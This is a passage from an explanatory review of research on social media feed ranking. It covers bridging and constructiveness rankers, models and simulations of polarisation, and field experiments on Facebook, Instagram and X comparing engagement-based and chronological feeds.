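A third ranker promoted posts that defy party stereotypes, on the theory that people dislike opponents partly because they imagine them to be more extreme and more alike than they are. The team gave GPT-4o, a larger model, examples of surprising posts, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African Americans or Texas producing more solar energy than California, and of unsurprising ones, such as a Republican calling for lower taxes. The ranker also favoured posts that a user would probably disagree with if they came from sources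 the user usually agreed with, because people may take a challenge from their own side more seriously. Filters removed conspiracy theories, outrage bait and very pessimistic posts. A feed of exceptions could give users a mistaken idea of what most opponents believe, although their existing idea may be mistaken too.

### Asking users

A platform can also ask users what they think of a post. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Platforms typically asked whether a post was worth the user's time or good for the world. Because they put these questions to a random sample, the most active users cannot dominate the answers as they dominate likes. Few posts receive any answers, so platforms train a model on the available answers to predict what each user would say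 about each post. The ranker then includes the prediction as a term in its weighted sum.

Five of the seven platforms said they used such surveys. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, describes their use in recommendation as "far from pervasive", so the workshop may have attracted platforms that were unusually interested in them. The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Even a rough signal can shift a feed when applied to millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

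The wording of survey questions greatly affects the answers. Several workshop participants had found that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Most posts are at least worth someone's time, so YouTube offered options up to "absolutely outstanding" to separate the good from the very good.

Surveys can give a ranker legitimacy, because users say which posts they consider poor. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can also try different wordings until the answers to an innocuous question justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, users had less say in the ranking than they appeared to.

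### Judging sources and accounts

Ranking posts by their source avoids the difficulty of interpreting each one. The Add News ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge took posts from 95 outlets that NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, two companies that rate news organisations, both listed as highly reliable. A quarter of the posts came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. From these, the ranker picked the posts closest in topic to those the platform had recently shown the user. The designers did not try to preserve the political balance when matching topics, so a user could receive a lopsided selection.

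A list of sources is easy to inspect and works as soon as an outlet publishes something. But a reliable outlet can publish a bad article, and a careful new outlet may not be on any list. Whoever draws up the list also gains influence over what people read.

Platforms can also judge accounts. In the 2025 experiments on popularity-based rankings, people with more extreme views engaged more and so pushed extreme content up for everyone. One proposed remedy, diversified extremity, gives extreme accounts less weight. For example, if a platform ranks posts by likes but halves the weight of likes from accounts at either end of the political range, a post with 30 likes from such accounts scores 15 and ranks below a post with 20 likes from moderates. But people with extreme views don't necessarily behave badly, so this method can reduce a courteous radical's influence without affecting a rude centrist's.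 A view that looks extreme in one decade or country may also be ordinary in another.

### Ranking for accurate beliefs

Bridging rewards agreement, which doesn't always help a society when a question has a correct answer. Suppose the sea will rise by 50 centimetres and two people guess 30 and 70. Each is off by 20, but their average is right. If a feed leads both to guess 35, each is closer to the truth, but their average is now off by 15.

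*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) tested intelligence-based ranking, which promotes posts likely to change beliefs in ways that make the group's combined judgement more accurate. Participants could upvote a post, downvote it or pass. Liberals saw the posts with the highest total of conservative upvotes and liberal passes, and conservatives saw those with the highest total of liberal upvotes and conservative passes. In a liberal's feed, a post with 30 conservative upvotes and 25 liberal passes (55 in total) would rank above one with 40 and 10 (50 in total). The rule is meant to surface "inconvenient facts" that a user's own side neglects, but it does not check whether the posts are accurate. The experiment only partly supported the researchers' predictions.

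### Trading engagement against constructiveness

A platform that adopts any of these signals still has to decide how much engagement to give up for it. The simplest formula mixes the two:

score = (1 − *w*)*E* + *wC*

A post's ranking score is (1 − *w*)*E* + *wC*, where *E* is predicted engagement, *C* is the constructiveness score, and *w* is the weight on constructiveness, from 0 to 1. Suppose post 1 has *E* = 0.9 and *C* = 0.2, and post 2 has *E* = 0.6 and *C* = 0.8. Post 1 then scores 0.9 − 0.7*w* and post 2 scores 0.6 + 0.2*w*, so post 2 ranks higher once *w* exceeds 1/3. In general, the order changes when *w* equals the engagement gap divided by the sum of the engagement and constructiveness gaps, here 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6).

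The weight at which the order flips depends on how *E* and *C* are scaled. If the engagement scores differed by only 0.03, a weight of about 5% would reverse the order. A platform therefore has to put *E* and *C* on comparable scales, or *w* will be hard to interpret. MySky lets its users set the weight with a slider.

A post's position affects how many people it reaches. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people the same Reddit posts in different orders. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that someone would choose to read it by about 40%, but people did not think its quality was any worse.

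Classifier bias can undo a flip. If the classifier marks down post 2 for its dialect, lowering its *C* from 0.8 to 0.5, the flip moves from *w* = 1/3 to *w* = 1/2. At *w* = 0.4, post 2 would then lose by 0.62 to 0.56, when with its true score it would have won by 0.68 to 0.62.

The formula may overstate how much engagement a platform loses by promoting constructive posts, because *E* usually predicts immediate reactions. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook removed some quality signals from the feeds of a random group of users, the group saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but was less active after two years. When YouTube ranked videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and was growing by three months. Workshop participants generally believed that many quality signals, though not all, help keep users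 in the long run.

A heavier weight on *C* also gives authors more reason to write for the classifier. At *w* = 0.4, the author of post 1 needs to raise its *C* only from 0.2 to 0.4 to retake the lead, with a score of 0.70. Under the six-attribute average, a courteous opening and a token question would be enough if they raised respect and curiosity by 0.6 each. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an author could open courteously and place an insult after that point.

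The designers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge count on people to respond by writing more constructive posts, though their experiment did not test this. Whether people would argue more constructively or only sound more polite depends on how well the classifier distinguishes the two. Platforms can make superficial politeness less effective by combining text scores with survey answers or approval from readers with diverse views, since polite phrases alone are less likely to win over readers who disagree.

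## What models, simulations and laboratory experiments show

A ranker affects what people read, and therefore what they like, share and write, which in turn affects what the ranker promotes. This loop is hard to observe on a live platform, so many researchers study it in artificial settings. Some describe users with a few equations, some simulate a platform with software users, and others show real people a feed that the researchers control.

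### Why weight on sharing favours the extremes

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models a platform whose users want to learn the true value of something, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each user starts with a rough estimate, and each news item also contains one. Both sets of estimates follow bell curves centred on the true value, so large errors are rare and overestimates are as common as underestimates.

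Users arrive one at a time and see the items in order of popularity. Before clicking, they can tell only which side an item takes. Most prefer their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top. After reading an item, a user may "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing. A click adds 1 to the item's popularity and a highlight adds a further *η*, and the next user sees the updated ranking. The platform chooses *η* to set how much an active reaction counts, as X does with the weights in its formula.

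The results depend on two assumptions about highlighting. Users highlight only items within half a standard deviation of their own estimate, and users with extreme estimates are more likely to highlight anything at all. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that a user is the sort who highlights is

*p* = 1 − e^(−*z*²/2)

where *z* is the user's distance from the middle in standard deviations. The probability is 0 in the exact middle, 39% at a distance of 1 and 86% at a distance of 2.

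With these numbers, accurate items are at a disadvantage. An item that states the exact truth is close enough to the views of about 38% of users to appeal to them, but only about 4% of those users are active, meaning that they highlight items. The item therefore appeals to about 1.5 active users in every 100 users. An item 1.5 standard deviations from the truth appeals to only 14% of users, but about 60% of them are active, which makes about 8 in every 100. The table shows each item's expected gain in popularity per click. It ignores users' preference for clicking on their own side, which would widen the gap.

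| Weight on a highlight (*η*) | Item at the truth | Item 1.5 standard deviations away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 9.2 |

With a high *η*, the extreme item climbs the ranking. Moderate users then click on it because it is near the top, even though they would never share it. When Germano and colleagues raised *η* from 0 to 100 in simulations, the average distance between what users read and the truth grew from 2.4 to 3.6, and the gap between what the two sides read grew from 1.8 to 2.8. Total engagement also rose, which gives a platform a commercial reason to choose a high weight. The researchers also prove that all three quantities rise with *η*, assuming an item's average rank improves linearly with its expected popularity.

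In the model, "polarisation" means the gap between what the two sides read. It does not cover how they feel about each other or how much reading changes their opinions.

The result reverses if moderate users are just as likely to highlight as extreme ones. Most users are near the truth, so their highlights push accurate items up. A higher *η* then reduces misinformation and polarisation while still increasing engagement. Likes and shares might therefore work well for ranking restaurant reviews and badly for ranking political news. Germano and colleagues cite a study of more than 10 million US Facebook users in which shares of political and world news clustered at the two ideological extremes, while shares of sport and entertainment did not. The 2025 experiments on popularity-based rankings found a similar pattern for news.

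Personalising the model's rankings, so that each side's ranking depends mostly on its own members' reactions, raises engagement and polarisation but barely changes misinformation, because users swap errors in one direction for errors in the other. Germano and colleagues propose discouraging high values of *η* by taxing platforms for each like or share, which regulators could count without having to decide which posts are false.

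Facebook's 2018 switch to "Meaningful Social Interactions" ranking, which gave active reactions more weight, offers a rough test of the model. Germano and colleagues compared Italians who used the internet to form political opinions with those who did not, before and after the change. Relative to the others, the internet users became 4.6 percentage points more likely to place themselves outside the political centre. Their affective polarisation rose by 0.067 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.57, or about 0.12 standard deviations. (The article's text gives 0.9, which does not match its estimates.) In US surveys, Facebook users became about 7 points more likely to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, relative to users of other social media.

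This evidence is weaker than an experiment. The Italian survey had no questions about Facebook. Italy also held an election soon after the change, although excluding the months before the vote made the estimates larger. Facebook made its feeds more personalised at the same time as it changed the weights, so the surveys cannot isolate their effect.

### When removing posts enlarges a community

Germano's users never leave the platform. Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2023), in *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities*, study what happens when they can. Each person in this model speaks from one point on a line, which might represent left to right, and likes posts within some range of the line. People join or stay if the share of members whose posts they like is at least

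*θ* = *λb* / (1 + *λb*)

Here *b* is how much a disliked post bothers the person, compared with the pleasure of a liked one, and *λ* is the fraction of disliked posts that the ranker lets through. If a disliked post is as bad as a liked one is good (*b* = 1) and the ranker hides nothing (*λ* = 1), the person needs to like half of the members' posts. If the ranker hides three quarters of the disliked posts, the requirement falls to one fifth.

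Suppose that 99 people express views between 1 and 5 on a scale of opinion and like reading anything in that range. A troll posts from 10 and is happy to read anything. If the troll joins an empty platform first, the next visitor sees only the troll's posts and leaves, as does everyone after. The platform ends up with one member and one point of view. If a rule allows only speech between 1 and 5, the troll is excluded and the other 99 people join, so the community is larger and has a wider range of views.

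The outcome in this example depends on who arrives first. If 50 of the ordinary members had joined before the troll, the troll would account for only about 2% of the posts, and members who needed to like half of the posts would stay. The model shows that a few hostile people can empty a platform, but that doesn't mean they usually do.

Removing people can also shrink a community. Dwork and colleagues imagine four groups of equal size: far left, centre left, centre right and far right. Each person takes part only if they like at least a fifth of the posts. The far left likes posts from all four groups, while each of the others likes only its own posts and those of the group immediately to its left. If the platform bans the far left and the far right arrives first, neither centre group will join. If the platform allows the far left, that group always joins, which attracts the centre left, then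 the centre right and finally the far right.

Simple rules work better when users are less tolerant. Dwork and colleagues prove that if everyone's threshold is above one half, some permitted range of speech will sustain a community at least 2*θ* − 1 times the size of the largest that could hold together, where *θ* is the lowest threshold. The guaranteed share is half when *θ* is 0.75 and a fifth when it is 0.6. There is no such guarantee when *θ* is one half or below. Tolerant people may join alongside others they dislike, and their own posts can then drive others away.

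In the model, a perfect ranker (*λ* = 0) would never show anyone a post they disliked, so the platform could keep all its members without removing anything. But improving a ranker without making it perfect can shrink the community. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a forum about a sports league. With little personalisation, people who care about only one team stay away. Better personalisation brings them in, their posts fill the forum, and the members with general interests leave.

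In this model, moderators never make mistakes and users never change how they speak. Including wrongful removals would weaken the case for moderation, and letting users tone down their posts to stay within the rules would strengthen it.

### Disliking toxicity and disliking the other side

Users in Dwork's model dislike a post only for its position on the line, but in *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) they can also dislike it for being toxic. Readers lose *α* in utility when a post comes from the opposing side and 1 − *α* when it is toxic. If *α* is 0.6, a civil post from an opponent bothers them more than a toxic post from an ally. Readers like or dislike posts accordingly, with some random variation, and authors decide whether to post by weighing the likes they expect against the dislikes.

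In this model, a platform removes toxic posts from both sides by the same rule. The remaining posts have less competition, so each reaches more readers. This helps an author only if those readers' net reaction is positive. Suppose that *α* is 0.6, one side makes up 70% of users, and a dislike hurts as much as a like pleases. Readers from an author's own side like a civil post with probability 0.50 and dislike it with probability 0.25, for a net reaction of +0.25. Readers from the other side like it with probability 0.20 and dislike it with probability 0.55, for a net reaction of −0.35.

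| Author of a civil post | From own side | From other side | Average reaction per reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the majority | 0.7 × 0.25 | 0.3 × −0.35 | +0.07 |
| In the minority | 0.3 × 0.25 | 0.7 × −0.35 | −0.17 |

Majority authors gain from a larger audience, while minority authors lose from it. So when the platform removes toxic posts, civil members of the majority post more and civil members of the minority post less, even if both sides have the same number of toxic users. An outsider might notice the minority posting less and suspect the moderators of bias, although the rule was neutral and the missing posts were never written.

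With these group sizes, the split occurs when *α* is between about 0.36 and 0.83. Removing toxic posts encourages civil authors on both sides when *α* is below that range and discourages them when it is above. Readers on both sides benefit from seeing less toxicity, but majority readers gain more because more of the remaining posts come from their own side.

Bao and Liu argue that any policy that changes who sees a post can have such effects, so downranking toxic posts might discourage a minority as much as removing the posts would. Showing posts mainly to the author's own side protects minority authors from hostile readers but shrinks their audience. It encourages toxic minority authors too if moderation is weak.

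Adding neutral users, who care only about toxicity, helps if there are enough of them. When a dislike hurts authors as much as a like pleases them, these users post more under stricter moderation only if they make up more than half of the platform's users. Otherwise they behave like another minority.

The model treats toxicity as a fixed trait, so nobody in it learns to write more politely. Bao and Liu did not test it on a real platform, and the value of *α* on X or Facebook is unknown.

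### Simulated users

Equations can describe only very simple people. Agent-based models, which simulate many interacting software agents, can represent more varied people, and language models can now supply the agents' words and choices. In *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Alternative News Feed Algorithms*, Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023) gave 500 agents profiles based on the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of US voters. The agents read and shared news stories, and liked or commented on each other's posts, under three feeds.

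One feed showed agents popular posts from accounts they followed. It produced little hostility but also little conversation between the parties. Another feed showed popular posts from everyone, which led to more contact between the parties and more toxicity. The bridging feed promoted posts that agents with opposing political views had liked, and it produced conversation across party lines with less toxicity.

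*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reports less encouraging results. Its simulated agents could post, repost and follow each other on a very basic platform. Three familiar problems appeared without any sophisticated engagement-based ranking: agents followed their own side, a small elite received most of the attention, and the more partisan voices spread further. The researchers then tried six remedies, which brought modest improvements at best. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but amplified extreme voices more. A bridging ranker weakened the link between partisanship and attention but concentrated attention on fewer accounts.

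The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the 2023 study measured how civil the conversation was, while the 2025 study measured the network that formed as agents chose whom to follow. A ranker could make individual conversations friendlier and still leave a small elite with most of the audience. The 2023 ranker also relied on approval from political opponents, while the 2025 ranker favoured posts whose text showed constructive qualities, which is closer to a constructiveness score.

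Simulations let researchers change the feed for everyone at once, follow the effects as they build up, and rerun the same platform with a different ranker. No outside researcher can do that on Facebook. Simulations can also show that a problem might arise from a few simple factors, as Larooij and Törnberg did for echo chambers, and expose side effects worth looking for on real platforms.

Simulations that use language models can't show how much a ranker would change real people. A model asked to play a conservative from Ohio draws on what people have written about conservatives as well as what conservatives write, so it may exaggerate differences between the parties. Developers also train these models to be polite, which could make a bridging feed look more successful than it would be with real users. Simulated users may report feeling warmer towards their opponents, but they have no feelings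 for a survey to measure. More capable models will write more convincing posts, but they may still simulate people's behaviour inaccurately.

Assumptions are also harder to see in simulations that use a language model to represent users. In Germano's model, the result depends on whether extreme users share more, and anyone can change that assumption and see the result reverse. In a language-model simulation, the same assumption is implicit in the model's training. Researchers can compare the agents' behaviour with real data, but many mechanisms can produce the same echo chamber, so a simulation that reproduces an echo chamber may still get the effect of a new ranker wrong.

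### Testing bridging on real beliefs

Burton and colleagues tested their intelligence-based ranking, which aims to make groups more accurate, alongside bridging and engagement rankings. They recruited about 500 Americans to react to 72 short posts on six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

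These participants upvoted 57% of the posts that agreed with their existing view and 24% of those that disagreed with it. They were also more likely to upvote or downvote toxic posts.

The researchers used these reactions to build five feeds for another 1,000 people, half of them recruited as liberals and half as conservatives. Each person gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, read three posts on the topic, and gave an opinion again. The feeds worked as follows:

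- The random feed showed any three posts.
- The plain engagement feed showed the posts with the most upvotes and downvotes combined.
- The personalised engagement feed showed the posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own side.
- The bridging feed showed the posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes.
- The intelligence-based feed showed posts that the other side upvoted and the reader's own side tended to pass over.

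To measure consensus, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each feed and checked how the spread of their opinions had changed. They then compared groups from different feeds. The table shows how often a group from the bridging or intelligence-based feed did better than a group from another feed, with 50% meaning no difference. The figures come from the 2024 version of the study.

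| Compared with | Bridging: consensus | Intelligence-based: accuracy of the group's average | Intelligence-based: accuracy of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Plain engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

Bridging produced more consensus than personalised engagement but less than the other feeds, including a feed of three posts chosen at random. The researchers call this partial support for bridging, but the threshold they set before the experiment was low. Bridging only had to score above 51% against at least one of the four alternatives. In *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* (University of Copenhagen), Burton fairly says that bridging increased consensus "in some cases".

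The bridging rule was also a weak form of diverse approval, because it rewarded balance without requiring much approval. A post with 20 upvotes from each side would rank above one with 120 from liberals and 100 from conservatives. Community Notes would probably reject a note that so few people on either side found helpful. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about rankers that reward strong approval from both sides.

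The accuracy results rest on only three forecasts, so a feed could do well because its posts happened to favor the correct forecasts. That may be why the plain engagement feed, which readers found the least civil and most emotional, did better than the one designed for accuracy. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development) also stresses that the effects varied greatly by topic.

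The effect sizes in this study are not comparable with those from studies of individuals, because they are measured against the variation between groups of 100. Bridging's advantage over personalised engagement is 0.53 standard deviations on that scale. Groups differ from each other much less than individuals do, so the same change in opinion would be a far smaller fraction of the spread between individuals.

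Participants gave the personalised engagement feed the most upvotes and the fewest downvotes, and rated its posts the most insightful. But it also left them with the least consensus and the least accurate beliefs. Burton and colleagues reported the same pattern in the version they presented at the CHI conference in April 2026. This is a problem for platforms that try to improve their rankers by asking users which posts were worth their time, because if people find agreeable posts insightful, their answers could favour the feed that divides them most.

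### Learning what is normal

People also learn from their feeds how others behave. Someone who sees angry political posts all day may conclude that most people post angrily, and start to do the same. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, by the psychologist William Brady and colleagues, reports four preregistered studies of this process, with 7,295 participants on a simulated social media site. The researchers focused on political posts that favour the reader's own group or use moral or emotional language.

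Engagement-based ranking showed participants these posts more often than people wrote them. Participants then overestimated how normal such posts were, which helped explain why they said they intended to write more of them. This supports the idea that a different ranker could change what authors write, although people may not act on intentions they state in a study.

A bridging ranker reduced the number of such posts in the feed, but participants then underestimated how common some of them were. For example, if 20% of all political posts express moral anger, a feed where the share is 40% makes people look angrier than they are, and one where it is 5% makes them look calmer.

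Whether the calmer picture is a fault depends on what the ranker is for. It might make people more willing to talk to opponents, which is the purpose of bridging. But people who underestimate how strongly others feel about an injustice may also fail to take the complaint seriously. A ranker meant to show public opinion accurately would have to show anger in proportion, and so promote some posts that one side dislikes. The researchers have since tested rankers on Bluesky, a real platform (Northwestern University, 2026).

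### Demoting antidemocratic posts

Laboratory results are more favourable for rankers that push hostile posts down. Jia and colleagues used their eight-part scale of antidemocratic attitudes to alter the feeds shown to 1,380 Americans who identified with a party. In the first test, people scored the posts by hand. Removing high-scoring posts reduced dislike of the opposing party by 0.20 standard deviations, and downranking them reduced it by 0.25. On a feeling thermometer with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, these effects would be 4 and 5 degrees. Neither change harmed participants' experience or reduced their engagement.

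The team then repeated the experiment with GPT-4's scores on 558 people, and downranking again reduced dislike by 0.25 standard deviations. A platform could therefore use this method without paying people to read every post.

The small gap between removal and downranking suggests that a platform might get the benefit of removal while leaving the posts available to anyone who looks for them, though it does not show that downranking works better. In a short feed, participants can easily scroll to the demoted posts at the bottom, whereas users of X might never see them.

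The result also fits Germano's model better than it fits the simple view that ranking helps by finding posts both sides like. The result and the model both suggest that feeds do damage by giving prominence to a minority of posts, so reducing that prominence helps even if the ranker never finds posts with shared appeal.

### What an artificial feed leaves out

Models, simulations and experiments all give reasons to distrust engagement as a measure of a post's value. In Germano's model, giving extra weight to shares moves extreme items up the ranking. Simulated platforms amplified partisan voices. In experiments, people reacted more to toxic posts and formed a distorted view of what was normal. Agreement between the models and the simulations is limited evidence, because researchers build both from what they already believe about social media. The experiments provide more independent support.

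The evidence for bridging is less consistent. Bridging did well in one simulation, brought limited gains in another, and did worse than random selection in Burton's experiment. The results differ partly because researchers use "bridging" for very different rankers. Ranking by an even balance of upvotes, by approval from opponents or by constructive language can pick out different posts.

Experiments also require more attention than platforms do. Burton's participants had to deal with three posts on one topic and then immediately state their opinion on it. On a real feed, a political post may appear among unrelated ones, and the user may scroll past it. This could make laboratory effects larger than real ones. Repeated exposure could have the opposite effect, since small daily influences might add up over a year to more than one session can reveal.

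Real users also have relationships with the people whose posts they read. An angry post about a hospital closure means something different from a friend than from a stranger, and a feed of prepared posts removes that difference. It also leaves out how people change what they write in response to ranking. Nobody in Burton's second group could gain followers by writing a post that both sides approved of, or learn to write posts that the ranker wrongly scored as having that approval.

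Finally, participants who dislike an experimental feed have little reason to abandon it, because the study pays them and soon ends. Platform users can leave, and those who do may be the people the ranker was meant to reach. Co-author Philipp Lorenz-Spreen told the Max Planck Institute that a better algorithm has little value if "users just leave the platform". Burton's participants preferred the personalised engagement feed after reading only three posts per topic, so a platform that switched to bridging could soon lose users.

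## Field experiments that compared engagement ranking with simpler feeds

One argument for replacing engagement-based ranking is that it polarises people. Researchers have tested this on Facebook, Instagram and X by moving randomly chosen users to a simpler feed and comparing them with users who kept the ranked one. These experiments found that ranking changes what people see and how much they use the platform, but none found that a chronological feed made people dislike the other party less.

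### The 2020 election experiments

Around the 2020 US presidential election, researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a series of experiments. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text of the papers, and Meta could not block publication. Three of the experiments changed people's feeds for three months.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and gave some of them a chronological feed. The users with this feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, although those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes, including affective polarisation, did not measurably change.

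Another experiment, with about 23,000 Facebook users, removed reshared posts from some participants' feeds. Reshares carry a lot of political news, so these participants saw less of it and knew less about the news afterward. Their attitudes did not change either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andrew Guess.

The third experiment tested the theory that social media polarises people by enclosing them in echo chambers. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users. Software estimated the political leaning of each participant and of the friends, groups and pages in their feed. For half the participants, Facebook then downranked everything from sources on their own side, including non-political posts.

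The share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from sources with no clear leaning rose from 25.6% to 35.9%, a larger increase than for sources from the other side, whose share rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. Participants also resisted the change slightly, becoming more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on eight preregistered outcomes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. On a feeling thermometer with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, that threshold is 2.4 degrees, about half the effect Jia and colleagues found in the laboratory when they downranked antidemocratic posts.

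However, the Facebook experiment changed the politics of the sources much more than the tone of the posts. Uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, or from about eight a day to seven. The treatment also removed few political posts. Treated participants saw about 50 fewer like-minded posts a day, but only about 7% of what the median US user saw on Facebook was political. If the same share applied to the missing posts, the treatment removed three or four political ones a day. The result is strong evidence against a simple echo-chamber theory, but only weak evidence about hostility.

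Critics have also questioned whether Facebook's ranking algorithm was typical at the time. Around the election, Meta introduced temporary "break glass" measures to limit misinformation. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that these measures made the ranked feed more trustworthy than usual, so the comparison with a chronological feed may have made Meta's algorithm look better than it normally was. The experimenters stood by their findings and replied that they had already acknowledged the results might not apply to other periods.

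Random assignment still makes for a fair comparison between the two feeds as they ran in late 2020, but the criticism limits what the result shows about Facebook's ranker in an ordinary month. The problem is more serious for conclusions about misinformation, which the measures targeted, than for conclusions about echo chambers, because both groups in Nyhan's experiment used a ranked feed.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

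Many people in Meta's experiments had already used ranked feeds for years. If a ranked feed changes people mainly when they first use it, removing it later might not reverse the change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. X let users choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological feed, so the researchers could study people who started with either one.

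The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They analyzed the 4,965 people who finished the study as two experiments, based on the feed each person had used before. Among the roughly 1,200 (24%) who started with the chronological feed, they compared those switched to the ranked feed with those who stayed. Among the roughly 3,760 (76%) who started with the ranked feed, they compared those switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed.

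The table shows the difference that switching made, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues such as immigration, inflation and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
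| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the "on" column are statistically significant, and none in the "off" column is. When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. About 15% of participants said they had not used their assigned feed most of the time. The estimates include these people, so the effect on those who complied was probably slightly larger.

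The mix of posts in the ranked feed partly explains the result. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts hardly differed. News outlets supplied 11.3% of posts in the ranked feed, compared with 26.7% in the chronological feed, and political activists supplied 27.3%, compared with 21.5%.

The other part is whom people chose to follow. Participants who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. Gauthier and colleagues compared what participants' chronological feeds contained, or would have contained, at the end of the study. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Users who turn the algorithm off therefore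 keep some of its effects, because they still follow the same accounts.

This could explain why Meta's experiments found no effect. It would also fit a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook altogether, and so lost contact with the accounts they followed, became less polarised. But the X users who chose a chronological feed were slightly older and better educated than other users, and followed the news more. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers could not adjust for personality traits, such as a desire for control, that might affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to it.

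Neither switch changed affective polarisation. The effect on ideological polarisation is less clear, because the conservative shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. If that pattern is real, the algorithm moved the parties further apart on policy without making them dislike each other more. The sample was too small to test the pattern reliably.

The direction of the shift is probably specific to X. On another platform, the posts that attract the most reactions might be about liberal activism or cooking. More generally, an experiment that only switches a ranker off can miss some of the ranker's political effects.

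### What engagement ranking adds to a feed

Even if rankers do not change lasting attitudes, they may fill feeds with hostility that users would rather avoid. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined this on Twitter in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranker chose for each of 806 users, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order, without seeing which feed each came from.

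The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, the ranked ones expressed more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (0.37). Readers also said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other side (0.17).

That last result is compatible with the finding that seven weeks on X's ranked feed left affective polarisation unchanged. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt about a group immediately after reading a particular tweet. Such reactions may fade within minutes or add little to existing dislike. Their effect size is also based on the spread of reactions to tweets, so it cannot be compared directly with a change on a feeling thermometer.

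For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but preferred the chronological political tweets to the ranked ones, by 0.18. Yet in Twitter's own tests, the ranker had increased the time people spent on the platform. For political content, time spent and reactions are therefore poor evidence that users are getting what they want.

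Milli and colleagues used the same answers to build a different feed for each person. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the feed showed the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it removed tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed.

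A small change to the rule largely solved this problem. Suppose a user wants to see more of seven tweets and is indifferent to six. The original rule fills the last three places at random from the six, while the revised rule prefers those that don't attack political opponents. In the researchers' tests, the revised feed contained far less hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side. A platform could therefore combine users' preferences with a simple measure of hostility, although a test that reorders twenty tweets is weak evidence of how a system that chooses from thousands would behave. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

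### Replies to posts that people dislike

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) investigated why engagement and preference diverge. This is the study of 715 X users that Stanford HAI described, in which the "For You" feed tended to amplify posts that clashed with people's values. The researchers collected the data in September and October 2024 from a sample of Americans matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party.

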